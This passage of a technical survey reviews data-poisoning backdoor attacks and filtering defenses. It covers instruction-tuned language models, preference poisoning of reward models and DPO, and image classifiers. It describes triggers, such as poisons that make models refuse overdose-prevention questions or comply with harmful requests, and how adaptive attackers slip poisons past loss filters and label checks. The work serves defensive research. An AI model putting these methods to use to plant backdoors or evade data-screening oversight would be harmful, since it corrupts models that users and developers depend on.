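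The defense worked on the larger Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, where attack success was between 0% and 19.5%. However, all these tests were on classification, and Liu and colleagues note that extending the method to models that generate text would take substantial changes. The method also works only if a small network can learn the trigger, which is less certain when poisoned examples make up much less than 5% of the data.

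### Removing high-loss instructions

Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests paired with good responses, often from many sources. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested a loss filter on such data. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. Their trigger phrase, "James Bond", was meant to make the model judge any text containing it favorably.

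The attackers searched for texts that mentioned the trigger, "James Bond", often and that another language model rated as very negative, then labeled them "positive". When 100 of these examples made up about 2% of the training data, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data.

The poisons should suit a loss filter, since the selection favors texts whose content strongly contradicts the new label. The defense trained a model on the poisoned data for a few epochs, ranked all the examples by loss and deleted those at the top. How well it worked depended heavily on when training stopped:

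| Model that computed the loss | Data deleted to catch half of the poisons |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

After six epochs, the ranking was no better than deleting examples at random, which would catch half of the poisons by removing half of the data. Even at its best point, the filter removed roughly 265 clean examples to catch 50 poisons. When Wan and colleagues retrained the model without the deleted examples, it still misclassified 35.2% of the triggered texts, and its validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

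Stopping the original training after two epochs worked better against the backdoor. The misclassification rate was 21.4%, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs. Trimmed loss on images also needed early stopping, but here the defender could use early stopping without any filter.

Correctly labeled poisons were weaker than mislabeled ones. 100 of them caused a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 caused a rate of only 77.6%. Wan and colleagues expected a loss filter to help against these poisons too, because they had selected them for high loss under another model, but they tested the filter only on mislabeled poisons.

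The 50 poisoned examples left after filtering in this experiment were 1% of a small dataset, but they might be no less dangerous in a larger one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning depends mainly on how many poisoned examples the model trains on, not on their share of the data. The backdoor in that study made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

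### The opposite ranking in 2026

The T5 result is now mainly of historical interest. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same kind of loss filter to wrong-label poisons in newer models and found the reverse. The poisons had lower loss than the clean examples, with an AUROC of 0.029 in one test and 0.000 in two others, where guessing would give 0.5. A defender who deleted the highest-loss examples would have to remove nearly all the clean data before reaching most of the poisons.

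The study used two openly available models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, and three tasks. On multiple-choice exam questions, the trigger was an unusual format for the option labels, and the poisoned examples gave the first option as the answer. On tweets, the trigger was any mention of AI, and the poisoned label was "negative". The third task was answering sensitive but harmless questions, and the attack made the model refuse requests about preventing self-harm or drug overdoses. At poisoning rates of 2% to 10%, the attacks succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.

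In the last two tasks, the attacker selected texts already about the chosen topic and changed only their labels or answers. These are therefore label-only attacks, but the model can learn the trigger from the training data.

These models are about the same size as the T5 model, so size does not explain the reversal. The difficulty of the clean examples is probably one factor. An exam question can have a high loss because the model can't answer it correctly, whereas "choose the first option when the format is unusual" is an easy rule to learn. When the loss is measured may also matter, as it did for Wan and colleagues. As with images, a defender can't tell from the loss ranking alone whether to delete the high-loss or the low-loss examples.

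Developers would not detect the attack by checking clean accuracy either. Wu, Hong and colleagues designed the poisoned datasets to raise the model's benchmark score. The score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, which gives developers a reason to use the data.

*GradSentry* (2026) filters examples using gradients instead of loss. It computes the change that each example alone would make to the model's weights, then measures the spectral entropy of that change, which is low when the change is concentrated in a few directions and high when it is spread over many. Poisons had higher entropy than clean examples across the attacks and datasets tested, and removing them preserved performance on the clean task. The method does not depend on whether poisons have high or low loss, but computing a separate gradient for every example can take a lot of memory.

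There is little direct evidence on current language models. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes defenses for instruction-tuned models as underexplored, and the new loss-filter test covers only two small models. Image results can't substitute for this evidence, because the two language-model tests contradict each other.

### When the answer is free text

Unlike the label "cat" on a picture of a dog, a poisoned answer may be accurate and fluent. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) attacks models that answer open-ended questions, which it describes as having "no ground-truth labels". Its poisoned data can train a model to mention a product or to refuse too many requests. An answer that recommends a particular brand of coffee might be useful, so premise 1 no longer has a clear test.

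Loss is also harder to interpret. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the loss of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is usually an average over its $n$ tokens:

$$\ell(x,y)=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a poisoned example answers a harmless question with a standard 20-token refusal. The model gives the first token a probability of only 2%, for a loss of 3.9. The other 19 tokens are easy to predict once the refusal has begun, so they have a loss of 0.1 each, and the average over the whole refusal is 0.29. A good 200-token answer, which could be worded in many ways, might average 1.0. A filter that deletes high-loss examples would therefore remove the good answer first, even though the model was unlikely to refuse. Summing the losses instead of averaging them would widen the gap, with totals of 5.8 for the refusal and 200 for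 the good answer.

A defender can instead filter examples by the quality of their answers. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2024) used 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training data, to raise the share of negative responses to questions about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. The paper identifies quality filtering as an effective defense. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' use of outside models to check image labels, but whether an answer is good is a less precise question than whether an image shows a cat, so a well-written answer with a subtle bias could plausibly pass.

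### Flipped preferences

Many developers also train language models on preferences. A person compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and a "reward model" learns to give that answer a higher score. A later training stage uses these scores to improve the language model. An attacker who swaps the better and worse answers changes only a binary label and leaves both texts intact. This attack is the closest modern equivalent of relabeling a dog as a cat, and *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also compares it to label flipping in classification.

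If $z$ is the score of the answer marked better minus the score of the other, the standard loss is

$$\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

Flipping the label raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13 for a clear-cut pair with $z=2$, but only from 0.60 to 0.80 for a close call with $z=0.2$.

Many preference pairs are close calls on which people honestly disagree. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences have no objective standard, so even a person who checks every pair can't reliably tell a malicious choice from an unusual one. In their experiments on a safety dataset, flipping 0.3% of the pairs promoted the attacker's chosen answers almost 100% of the time. The attack still worked nearly every time after they applied several defenses designed for other kinds of poisoning.

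Those attacks had no trigger, but flipped preferences can also plant a backdoor. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, write longer answers to questions that begin with "How". The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% without it. *PoisonBench* (2025) tested poisoned preferences on 22 models and found that larger models were not always more resistant. The effect of the poisoning could also extend to triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

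Wang, Wu and colleagues tried a loss filter too, although only on a version of their attack without a trigger. They flipped 5% of the pairs to favor longer answers, then deleted the 5% with the highest training loss:

| Reward model's training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| Poisoned | 85.6 | 9.9% |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 76.8 | 12.0% |

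The filter removed about 40% of the extra length but made the model less safe. One reason is probably that the attack's flipped labels raise the loss only slightly. To preserve the model's safety training, the attack flips only pairs whose two answers have similar scores under a clean reward model. Many correct labels also produce high losses. Even the reward model trained on clean data gave the safer answer the higher score in only 70% of test pairs, so it would misrank about three in ten correctly labeled pairs. Deleting such pairs removes useful safety data.

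### Training methods for noisy preferences

Some methods train directly on noisy preferences instead of filtering them. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested several such methods, all variants of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), on a simple model using 160,000 pairs of Reddit posts. DPO trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

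One variant assumes that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. It replaces the ordinary loss with

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon=0.3$, each pair's gradient is 2.5 times as large at the start of training as under ordinary DPO. The 30% of labels that are wrong cancel part of the gradient from the 70% that are right, so the average gradient matches that of clean data. If an attacker chooses flips that all favor the same outcome, they don't cancel this way, and the correction amplifies their effect.

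A second variant gives less weight to high-loss pairs, so it is a gradual form of small-loss selection. A third deletes the pairs that could change the model most if their labels were flipped. The size of that change depends on how different the two answers are, regardless of which is labeled better, so this variant does not try to detect wrong labels.

The table shows the KL divergence between each model's answer probabilities and those of a model trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference. In every column, 30% of the labels were flipped. The "largest impact" attack flips exactly the pairs that the third variant deletes. The targeted attack, from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), combines flips to push the model toward a chosen set of preferences.

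| Training method | Random flips | Largest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight on high-loss pairs | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Deletion by possible impact | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for moving far from the starting model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Deletion and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

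The correction worked better than any other method against random mistakes but did worst against the targeted attack, where it left the model almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. Giving less weight to high-loss pairs failed almost as badly. Yang and colleagues explain that once a model has fitted the flipped pairs, correctly labeled pairs that contradict them can have higher loss and so lose influence.

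Deleting pairs by their possible impact caught only 42% of the targeted flips and discarded many unflipped pairs. The penalty helped more because it limited how far any labels could move the model. Two methods designed for changes in the data rather than wrong labels did slightly better still against the targeted attack, at 0.103 and 0.107. The drawback of all these safer options is that they left the model 0.07 to 0.10 away from the clean one even when no labels were flipped.

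The attacks in this experiment changed the model's preferences in general and used no trigger, so they were not backdoors. The main test also trained only a linear model on fixed text features, and an attacker would rarely control 30% of the labels. *SAFER* (2025) notes that most research on poisoned preferences demonstrates attacks rather than ways to detect or correct them. Whether cleaning preference labels would remove a triggered backdoor from a current language model is therefore still unknown.

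## Attackers who know the filter

Premise 5 is that an attacker cannot redesign the poisons to escape the filter. It holds only if the redesigned poisons either fail to pass the filter or become too weak to plant a backdoor.

### What the attacker knows

An adaptive attacker designs the poisons with a particular defense in mind. Let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poisons and $F$ the filter. An ordinary attacker chooses $P$ to maximize the attack success rate (ASR) of a model trained on $D\cup P$. An adaptive attacker maximizes the success rate after filtering:

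$$\max_P\ \mathrm{ASR}\big(\mathrm{train}(F(D\cup P))\big).$$

An attacker who knows the filter must make poisons that pass it and are still strong enough to plant the backdoor, and these two aims often conflict.

How well an attacker can balance them depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows only the type of defense, such as a filter for unusually low loss, can make the trigger harder to learn. One who knows the scoring rule can estimate the scores of candidate poisons in advance. One who also has the defender's encoder, code and cutoff can check exactly which poisons will pass. In all the experiments below, the attacker cannot control training once the victim has the data.

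### Cover samples

A cover sample is a training image that contains the trigger but keeps its correct label. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used cover samples against defenses such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which look for unusual groups in a network's internal representations. The attacker only needs to know the type of defense.

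The linear illustration shows the effect. Stamped dogs labeled "cat" make up a share $r$ of the training set and push the trigger weight up. Suppose that stamped dogs labeled "dog" make up a share $q$. They push the weight down, so after the first step it is

$$w_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,(r-q)\,a.$$

When there are equal numbers of poisons and cover samples, the weight stays at zero, so the patch has no effect yet and the poisons have a high loss however strong the trigger is.

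The pushes on the trigger weight stop canceling after that step. The classifier has begun to recognize dogs, so the cover samples have a low loss and push less, while the poisons have a high loss and push more. The trigger weight grows until the classifier gives stamped dogs a 50% probability of "cat", which is the best possible fit when half of a group of identical images are labeled "cat" and half are labeled "dog".

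Qi and colleagues put a weaker trigger in the training data than the one they used at test time, because a backdoor that leaves the model undecided is little use. In the linear illustration, the patch and the dog's appearance exactly balance in a stamped training image, so a stronger patch tips the prediction to "cat".

With ten classes, the first push cancels only partly because the cover samples have many different labels. But the stamped images of each class still have conflicting labels, so the network can't fit them all by associating the trigger with "cat".

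Qi and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisons. One adapts the Blend attack, with 150 cover samples, and the other uses patches, with 300 cover samples. Both vary the trigger from image to image.

| Attack | Success, no defense | Poisons SPECTRE found | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adapted Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
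| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Adapted patches | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |

The varied triggers without cover samples did not protect the adapted Blend attack from SPECTRE, which found 67.3% of the poisons and reduced the attack success rate to 9.1%.

Cover samples also weaken the attack. When their number rose from 150 to 450, adapted Blend's success rate with no defense in place fell from 76.5% to 56.5%. The attacker can't make up for this just by adding poisons, because both attacks became much easier to detect as the number of poisons approached 1,000.

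Qi and colleagues also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method by Li and colleagues that isolates the images with the lowest loss. Against both adapted attacks, none of the isolated images were poisons. This was only a small drop, because at this poisoning rate poisons made up just 4.2% of the isolated images for BadNets and 0.4% for Blend, neither of which used cover samples.

### Slow triggers and label checks

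Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, tested several methods that compare labels with images, a type the experiments above did not include. They used CIFAR-10 and two attacks, an ordinary corner patch ("Pattern") and the adapted Blend attack with cover samples ("AdapBlend"). They ran each attack at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, or 2,500 and 150 poisoned images.

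Their own defense combines a label check with a distance check and needs ten trusted images per class. The label check first trains the network on the trusted images for five epochs. It then assigns every training image to the class whose trusted images have the most similar features on average, and trains the network only on images whose label matches the assigned class. The distance check makes the network unlearn images whose features lie far from those of the trusted images with the same label.

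The table shows the share of poisons that each method found, with the share of clean images it wrongly flagged in parentheses.

| Method | Pattern, 5% | Pattern, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 95% (1%) | 2% (5%) | 0% (5%) | 0% (5%) |
| Progressive isolation | 95% (0%) | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Adaptive splitting | 100% (47%) | 12% (50%) | 39% (51%) | 33% (50%) |
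| Confusion training | 100% (23%) | 100% (41%) | 91% (62%) | 64% (69%) |
| Decoupled training | 99% (47%) | 100% (49%) | 97% (47%) | 100% (50%) |
| Label check alone | 1% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 98% (2%) | 95% (1%) |
| Distance check alone | 98% (2%) | 99% (1%) | 99% (2%) | 7% (1%) |
| Both checks | 99% (2%) | 100% (3%) | 96% (3%) | 86% (2%) |

The first three methods rely on networks learning poisons quickly, and using fewer poisons was enough to defeat them. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated 2,500 images in each test. At the 0.3% rate, these included three of the 150 Pattern poisons, whereas 2,500 random images would include seven or eight on average. The lower rate barely weakened Pattern, which still succeeded 99% of the time without a defense, but AdapBlend's success rate fell from 82% to 51%.

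Cover samples defeated the low-loss filters but made the label check work, because they slow the network's learning of the trigger. Until the network learns the trigger, it classifies a stamped image of a dog as a dog, so the label "cat" has a high loss. A filter that flags low-loss images misses this image, but a check that compares the label with the image's features flags it. Once the network has learned the trigger, both results reverse.

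Guo and colleagues confirmed this by adding cover samples to the Pattern attack at the 5% rate. The label check then produced a clean network, whereas without the cover samples it had found only 1% of the poisons and left the network backdoored.

Decoupled training also found nearly all the AdapBlend poisons, because it learns its features without labels. It flagged a high share of clean images because it always treats half of the dataset as suspect.

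Cover samples can even help a defender who checks labels, because their labels are correct and they stay in the training set after the check removes most of the poisons. If an attacker plants 150 poisons and 150 cover samples and the check finds 95% of the poisons, about eight stamped images with the false label remain alongside nearly 150 with correct labels. Most of the remaining stamped images therefore train the network to ignore the trigger.

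Pattern at 0.3% escaped the attacker's dilemma, however, by getting past both Anti-Backdoor Learning and the label check. The network apparently learned the patch too slowly for the poisons' loss to stand out, but quickly enough for its features to match the false labels. The label check is vulnerable here because it uses features from the network being trained. A frozen encoder would remove that weakness, but Guo and colleagues did not test one.

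### Poisons tailored to one defense

Attackers can also slow the learning by optimizing the trigger itself. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker does this for the trigger on every poisoned image. The resulting backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.99%, so the optimization did not noticeably weaken the attack, contrary to what Li and colleagues expected.

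Tailoring a trigger to a scoring rule is less reliable if the attacker has to guess how the victim's network will behave. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* tests its own scoring rule, which looks for images whose loss drops sharply in one epoch, against such an attacker. The attacker trained a separate clean network and used it to design a trigger that would make poisoned images score like clean ones. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without the defense and 1.4% with it. According to the paper, the trigger suited the attacker's network but transferred poorly to the victim's.

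Yet in Guo and colleagues' tests, the same defense found only 33–39% of the AdapBlend poisons while flagging half of the clean images, which is worse than random selection. AdapBlend's cover samples were not designed to evade this defense, but they succeeded where the tailored trigger had failed. A defense may therefore withstand its developers' own adaptive attack and still fail against a simpler one.

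An attacker who knows the full algorithm can still fail. The defense in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) divides the training data into groups and relies on the poisons ending up in only a few of them. The paper tested an attacker who ran the defender's algorithm on the clean data and spread the poisons evenly over the resulting groups. The defense still worked in 20 of 24 settings, compared with 22 when the poisons were chosen at random.

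Guo and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of their combined defense, including the training data and the network's architecture. They first combined correctly labeled poisons, to get past the label check, with cover samples, to get past the distance check. These measures undermined the attack itself, which succeeded only 2% of the time even at the 5% poisoning rate.

They then optimized a trigger directly against the defense, again with correct labels, and it fooled the network 66% of the time. But the same trigger worked 64% of the time on a network trained without any poisoned data. It was almost entirely an adversarial example, a change to an image that fools even a cleanly trained network. Cleaning the training data can't prevent that, and the result shows little about whether an attacker can get a backdoor past this defense.

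### Inconspicuous label flips

A label-only attacker has no trigger to adjust in the training data but can choose which labels to change. Dey and Islam gave such an attacker the defender's encoder, scoring code and cutoff. The attacker changed the labels that would contribute most to the backdoor, but only where the resulting score stayed below a chosen limit. The attacker also accounted for how changed labels close together make one another look normal.

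The prototype check did better than the coarser neighbor check against ordinary label flips. In the dog-to-cat attack, however, it caught only 1.4% of the flips designed to evade it, while the neighbor check caught 58.5% of them.

The neighbor check was also much harder to evade. At the same limit, the attacker could place only five flips under it, compared with 579 under the prototype check. With 20 neighbors, the neighbor score moves in steps of 0.05, and a dog relabeled "cat" scores low only if many of its neighbors are already labeled "cat". The prototype score varies smoothly, which gives the attacker many images just below the limit.

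However, mislabeled images that don't stand out contribute less to the backdoor. The next table shows the attack success rate after the defender deleted the most suspicious images and trained a new network. The first row repeats the earlier results for an attacker who ignores the filter, but with slightly more images deleted.

| Attacker | Defender uses neighbor check | Defender uses prototype check |
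|---|---|---|
| Ignores the filter | 53.6% | 24.3% |
| Evades the neighbor check | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Evades the prototype check | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Without any deletion, the evasive flips would have succeeded only four or five percentage points more often, compared with 94.7% for unrestrained flips. Evasion did not help the attacker meet the objective at the start of this section. Evading the prototype check led to the same final success rate as ignoring it, and evading the neighbor check made the attack far weaker than ignoring it.

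On truck-to-deer, the unrestricted attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, but the rate fell to 1.7% when the attacker had to hide from the filter by using only images with a neighbor score of 0.9 or less. An image meets that limit if at least two of its 20 neighbors agree with the new label. Only eight trucks in the training set would meet it if relabeled "deer".

These results favor the defender because the attacker was weaker than a real one might be. The attacker chose which images to relabel but kept the new labels from the original FLIP attack, and did not rerun FLIP's optimization under the limit. An attacker who did both could produce flips that are inconspicuous and still effective. Dey and Islam do not claim that their checks are robust to such an attacker.

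Better detection also stopped helping. In the bottom row of the table, the neighbor check caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype check caught 28.4%, but the attack success rates differed by only two percentage points, which could be chance. Switching to a check the attacker had not prepared for therefore brought no clear benefit, and in the middle row it made the result slightly worse.

Dey and Islam describe this as saturation but don't establish its cause. Some of the remaining attack success is ordinary confusion between dogs and cats. Deleting images near the boundary between the two classes may also increase that confusion and offset some of the benefit of removing more flips.

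### Wrong labels that networks learn first

Small-loss selection assumes that networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. A trigger can break this assumption, and so can a careful choice of wrong labels. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) designed label errors to defeat methods for learning from noisy labels. The errors are meant to lower accuracy on ordinary images, and they involve no trigger or backdoor.

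BadLabel relabels images far from the boundaries between classes. The relabeled images form clusters, whereas random errors are scattered. A network can learn a whole cluster at once, and in the experiments the wrong labels had a lower loss than the correct ones after only five epochs.

The table shows the best test accuracy during training on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | 40% random errors | 40% BadLabel | 60% BadLabel |
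|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 58.8% | 39.6% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 56.8% | 14.4% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 58.4% | 28.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 86.7% | 76.5% |

At 60%, co-teaching and DivideMix did considerably worse than no defense because they kept the low-loss examples, which were the wrong ones to keep.

Robust DivideMix is Zhang and colleagues' own defense. After a short warm-up, it shifts every label slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The loss rises more for wrong labels, so they end up with the higher loss and the method can separate them. Robust DivideMix does worse than the original DivideMix on some kinds of ordinary noise. With 80% random errors, for example, it reached 61.6%, compared with 82.0% for the original.

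BadLabel needs far more wrong labels than a backdoor does. Even its mildest version changes 10,000 labels, and co-teaching still did better than ordinary training in that case (80.4% against 76.8%). The results therefore don't show that 250 or 1,500 wrong labels could make small-loss selection do more harm than good.

The two ways of hiding wrong labels also seem hard to combine. BadLabel favors typical images, which a check on frozen features should easily flag as mislabeled when there are only a few of them. Dey and Islam's attacker favors borderline images, which a network would probably learn late in training. An attacker facing both kinds of filter would have to find images that evade both, but nobody in these studies tried.

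### Mixed labels

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, combine mislabeled and correctly labeled triggers for a different reason, to avoid side effects that make the backdoor easier to notice. In the running example, the attacker wants the network to classify patched dogs as cats, but the trained network may also classify patched trucks as cats. In a mixed-label attack, the attacker stamps the patch on dogs labeled "cat" and also on images of other classes that keep their correct labels, so the network learns to respond to the patch only on dogs.

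The correctly labeled images are cover samples, but none of them show dogs. Every stamped dog is labeled "cat", so similar images don't have conflicting labels, unlike in AdapBlend. The network can fit all of them by learning a more specific rule. It is unclear how much this slows learning.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on detectors that inspect a finished model without access to its training data. These detectors typically look for a class that the model predicts with unusual ease. On CIFAR-10, with 50 mislabeled BadNets images, one standard detector identified the backdoor and its target class in 94% of trials. Adding 50 correctly labeled stamped images reduced that rate to 48%. The rate for Yang and colleagues' best detector fell from 96% to 70%.

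They did not test loss filters or label checks. A check on frozen features should still flag the stamped dogs, because their labels contradict their content as much as before. It should keep most of the correctly labeled stamped images, which would continue to weaken the link between the patch and "cat".

### Defenses against strategies

The next table gives results for the main defenses. "Finds" is the share of poisons detected, and "success" is the attack success rate with the defense in place. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here tested that combination.

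| Defense | Few poisons | Cover samples | Tailored trigger | Inconspicuous flips | BadLabel (40%) | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed loss | about 1% success | – | – | – | – | – |
| Co-teaching, DivideMix | – | – | – | – | 57–58% accuracy | – |
| Confident learning | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | finds 2% | finds 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Adaptive splitting | finds 12% | finds 33–39% | 1.4% success | – | – | – |
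| Decoupled training | finds 100% | finds 97–100% | – | – | – | – |
| SPECTRE | finds 96–100% | finds 0–7% | – | – | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues' label check | finds 5% | finds 95–98% | – | – | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues' combined checks | finds 100% | finds 86–96% | 66% success (64% without poisons) | – | – | – |
| Neighbor check, frozen encoder | – | – | – | 14% success | – | – |
| Prototype check, frozen encoder | – | – | – | 24% success | – | – |

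## Backdoors whose labels are correct

Premise 1 requires each poison to have a label that its content contradicts. An attacker can violate this premise by poisoning only images of the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Turner and colleagues designed such an attack after their own loss filter had exposed mislabeled poisons. They reasoned that even if an attacker got past that filter, a person inspecting the suspicious images would still notice the wrong labels.

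### Making the image harder to use

The simplest version of the attack, stamping the patch on correctly labeled images, barely works. If the images show cats, the network can already recognize them by their fur and ears, so learning the patch helps it little. When Turner and colleagues tried this on each class of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images stamped. With wrong labels, about 75 stamped images are enough for a very successful attack.

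Their solution is to make the cats harder to recognize before stamping them. The attacker takes a separately trained classifier with parameters $\theta$ and looks for the small change to an image $x$ that most increases the loss on its correct label $y$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_\theta(x',y).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a cat. Such changes often mislead other networks too, including the victim's. The victim's network then has trouble learning the label "cat" from the animal itself, so it relies on the patch. With only 75 altered images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes.

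The linear illustration shows why the kind of difficulty matters. Suppose the stamped images are cats labeled "cat", and the attacker has lowered their content feature below $m$. With long enough training, the two weights approach the same ratio as the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Ordinary cats and dogs need $w_c m=1$, and the trigger has to make up any shortfall in the stamped images' margin. A dog stamped at test time then has a score of $w_t a-1$, and the classifier predicts "cat" if the score is positive.

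| Stamped training images | Content feature | Trigger's contribution, $w_t a$ | Score of a stamped dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cats | $m$ | 0 | −1 (dog) |
| Cats with no usable features | 0 | 1 | 0 (undecided) |
| Cats that look partly like dogs to the model | $-m/2$ | 1.5 | 0.5 (cat) |
| Dogs labeled "cat" | $-m$ | 2 | 1 (cat) |

The altered image therefore needs features that point to another class, because erasing the cat's features is not enough. The trigger then has to outweigh those features during training, as it must when the attacker stamps it on an image of a real dog. Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern with random noise: adding a little to images before stamping them strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. They suggest that a very noisy image has so few features left that the model can fit it with only a weak link between trigger and class.

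An attacker can also choose images that are already hard to learn. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports that poisoning the hard images in the target class gives a higher attack success rate than poisoning random ones. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes selecting hard images by their loss under a clean model, the size of their gradient, or how often a network forgets them during training.

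### Adding only a pattern

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, neither alter the content of the images nor select difficult ones. For traffic signs, they add a faint wave to some images of the target class. If an image is $W$ pixels wide, the brightness in column $j$ changes by

$$v(j)=\Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f j}{W}\right).$$

With $\Delta=20$ and $f=6$, the image gets six cycles of slightly lighter and darker stripes. Images of handwritten digits on a dark background instead get a gradual increase in brightness from left to right.

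The network could ignore these patterns, since the first row of the table applies to them. The attack can still work, probably because some images in any real class are hard to recognize and the pattern helps the network fit them. But the attacker has to poison a larger share of the class than with wrong labels, and the resulting link between the pattern and the class is often weak. In one test, 30% of the training images of the digit 7 had the pattern at strength 30. The network classified 49% of other digits as 7 when they had the pattern at that strength, and 87% at strength 80. The attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time because nobody inspects the test images for a faint pattern, as a defender might with the training data.

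### Why label checks miss these poisons

Let $s(x,\tilde y)$ be a score that measures only how badly an image's content disagrees with its label. The neighbor and prototype scores of Dey and Islam are of this type if the encoder ignores the trigger. Adding a trigger $T$ to a cat doesn't change what the picture shows, so

$$s(T(x),\text{cat})=s(x,\text{cat}).$$

Before the attacker stamped it, $x$ was an ordinary cat image with the correct label. If the attacker chose the cat images at random, the poisoned images' scores have the same distribution as those of clean cat images, and any cutoff removes the same share of both groups on average.

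Suppose the attacker stamps 500 cats and the filter flags 5% of each class whether or not the data contains poisons. It removes about 25 of the poisons and leaves 475. It also removes 5% of the clean images, so the poisoning rate is still 1% (475 out of 47,500). Running the filter again would not change the rate. To reduce the number of poisons to 75, the defender would have to delete 85% of the dataset.

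The prototype check may be even less likely to catch the poisons. An image scores exactly zero if its assigned class is also its best match, as was true of about 92% of the images in Dey and Islam's datasets. Most stamped cats would tie with those images at the bottom of the ranking.

Measurements by Zeng and colleagues are consistent with this argument. Their annotators flagged clean-label poisons only slightly more often than clean images. The researchers also tested automatic ways to choose 100 clean images from a class in which 10% of the images were poisons from Narcissus, the clean-label attack with an optimized trigger. Choosing the images whose pixels were closest to the class average gave 90 clean images, the same as random selection. In another test, they used the trained network to reconstruct a typical image of each class and chose the images closest to that reconstruction. All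 100 chosen images were poisons, presumably because the reconstruction included the trigger.

### When a correct label has a high loss

The argument assumes that the attacker leaves the content alone and chooses images at random, but the stronger clean-label attacks alter the content or select images deliberately. The model used to check labels may classify an altered image of a cat as a dog. Its prediction then conflicts with a correct label, so premise 2 holds even though premise 1 is false.

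In the linear illustration, stamped cats with unaltered content have a lower loss than clean images after the first training step, whatever the poisoning rate. If the attacker has reduced their content feature to zero, they have a lower loss only if

$$r a^2>(1-r)\,m^2.$$

With $m=1$ and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the threshold for $a^2$ is 199, about half the threshold of 396 for mislabeled dogs. If $a^2$ is below 199, the altered cats would have a high loss that a filter could use.

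In real networks, this seems to happen only in some attacks. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss of 300 altered and stamped automobile images throughout training and found that it was similar to the loss of clean images and often much lower. Loss fell quickly in nine attacks that Li and colleagues tested at a 10% poisoning rate, including those using altered images and the wave pattern. For the altered images, the loss was almost zero after two epochs.

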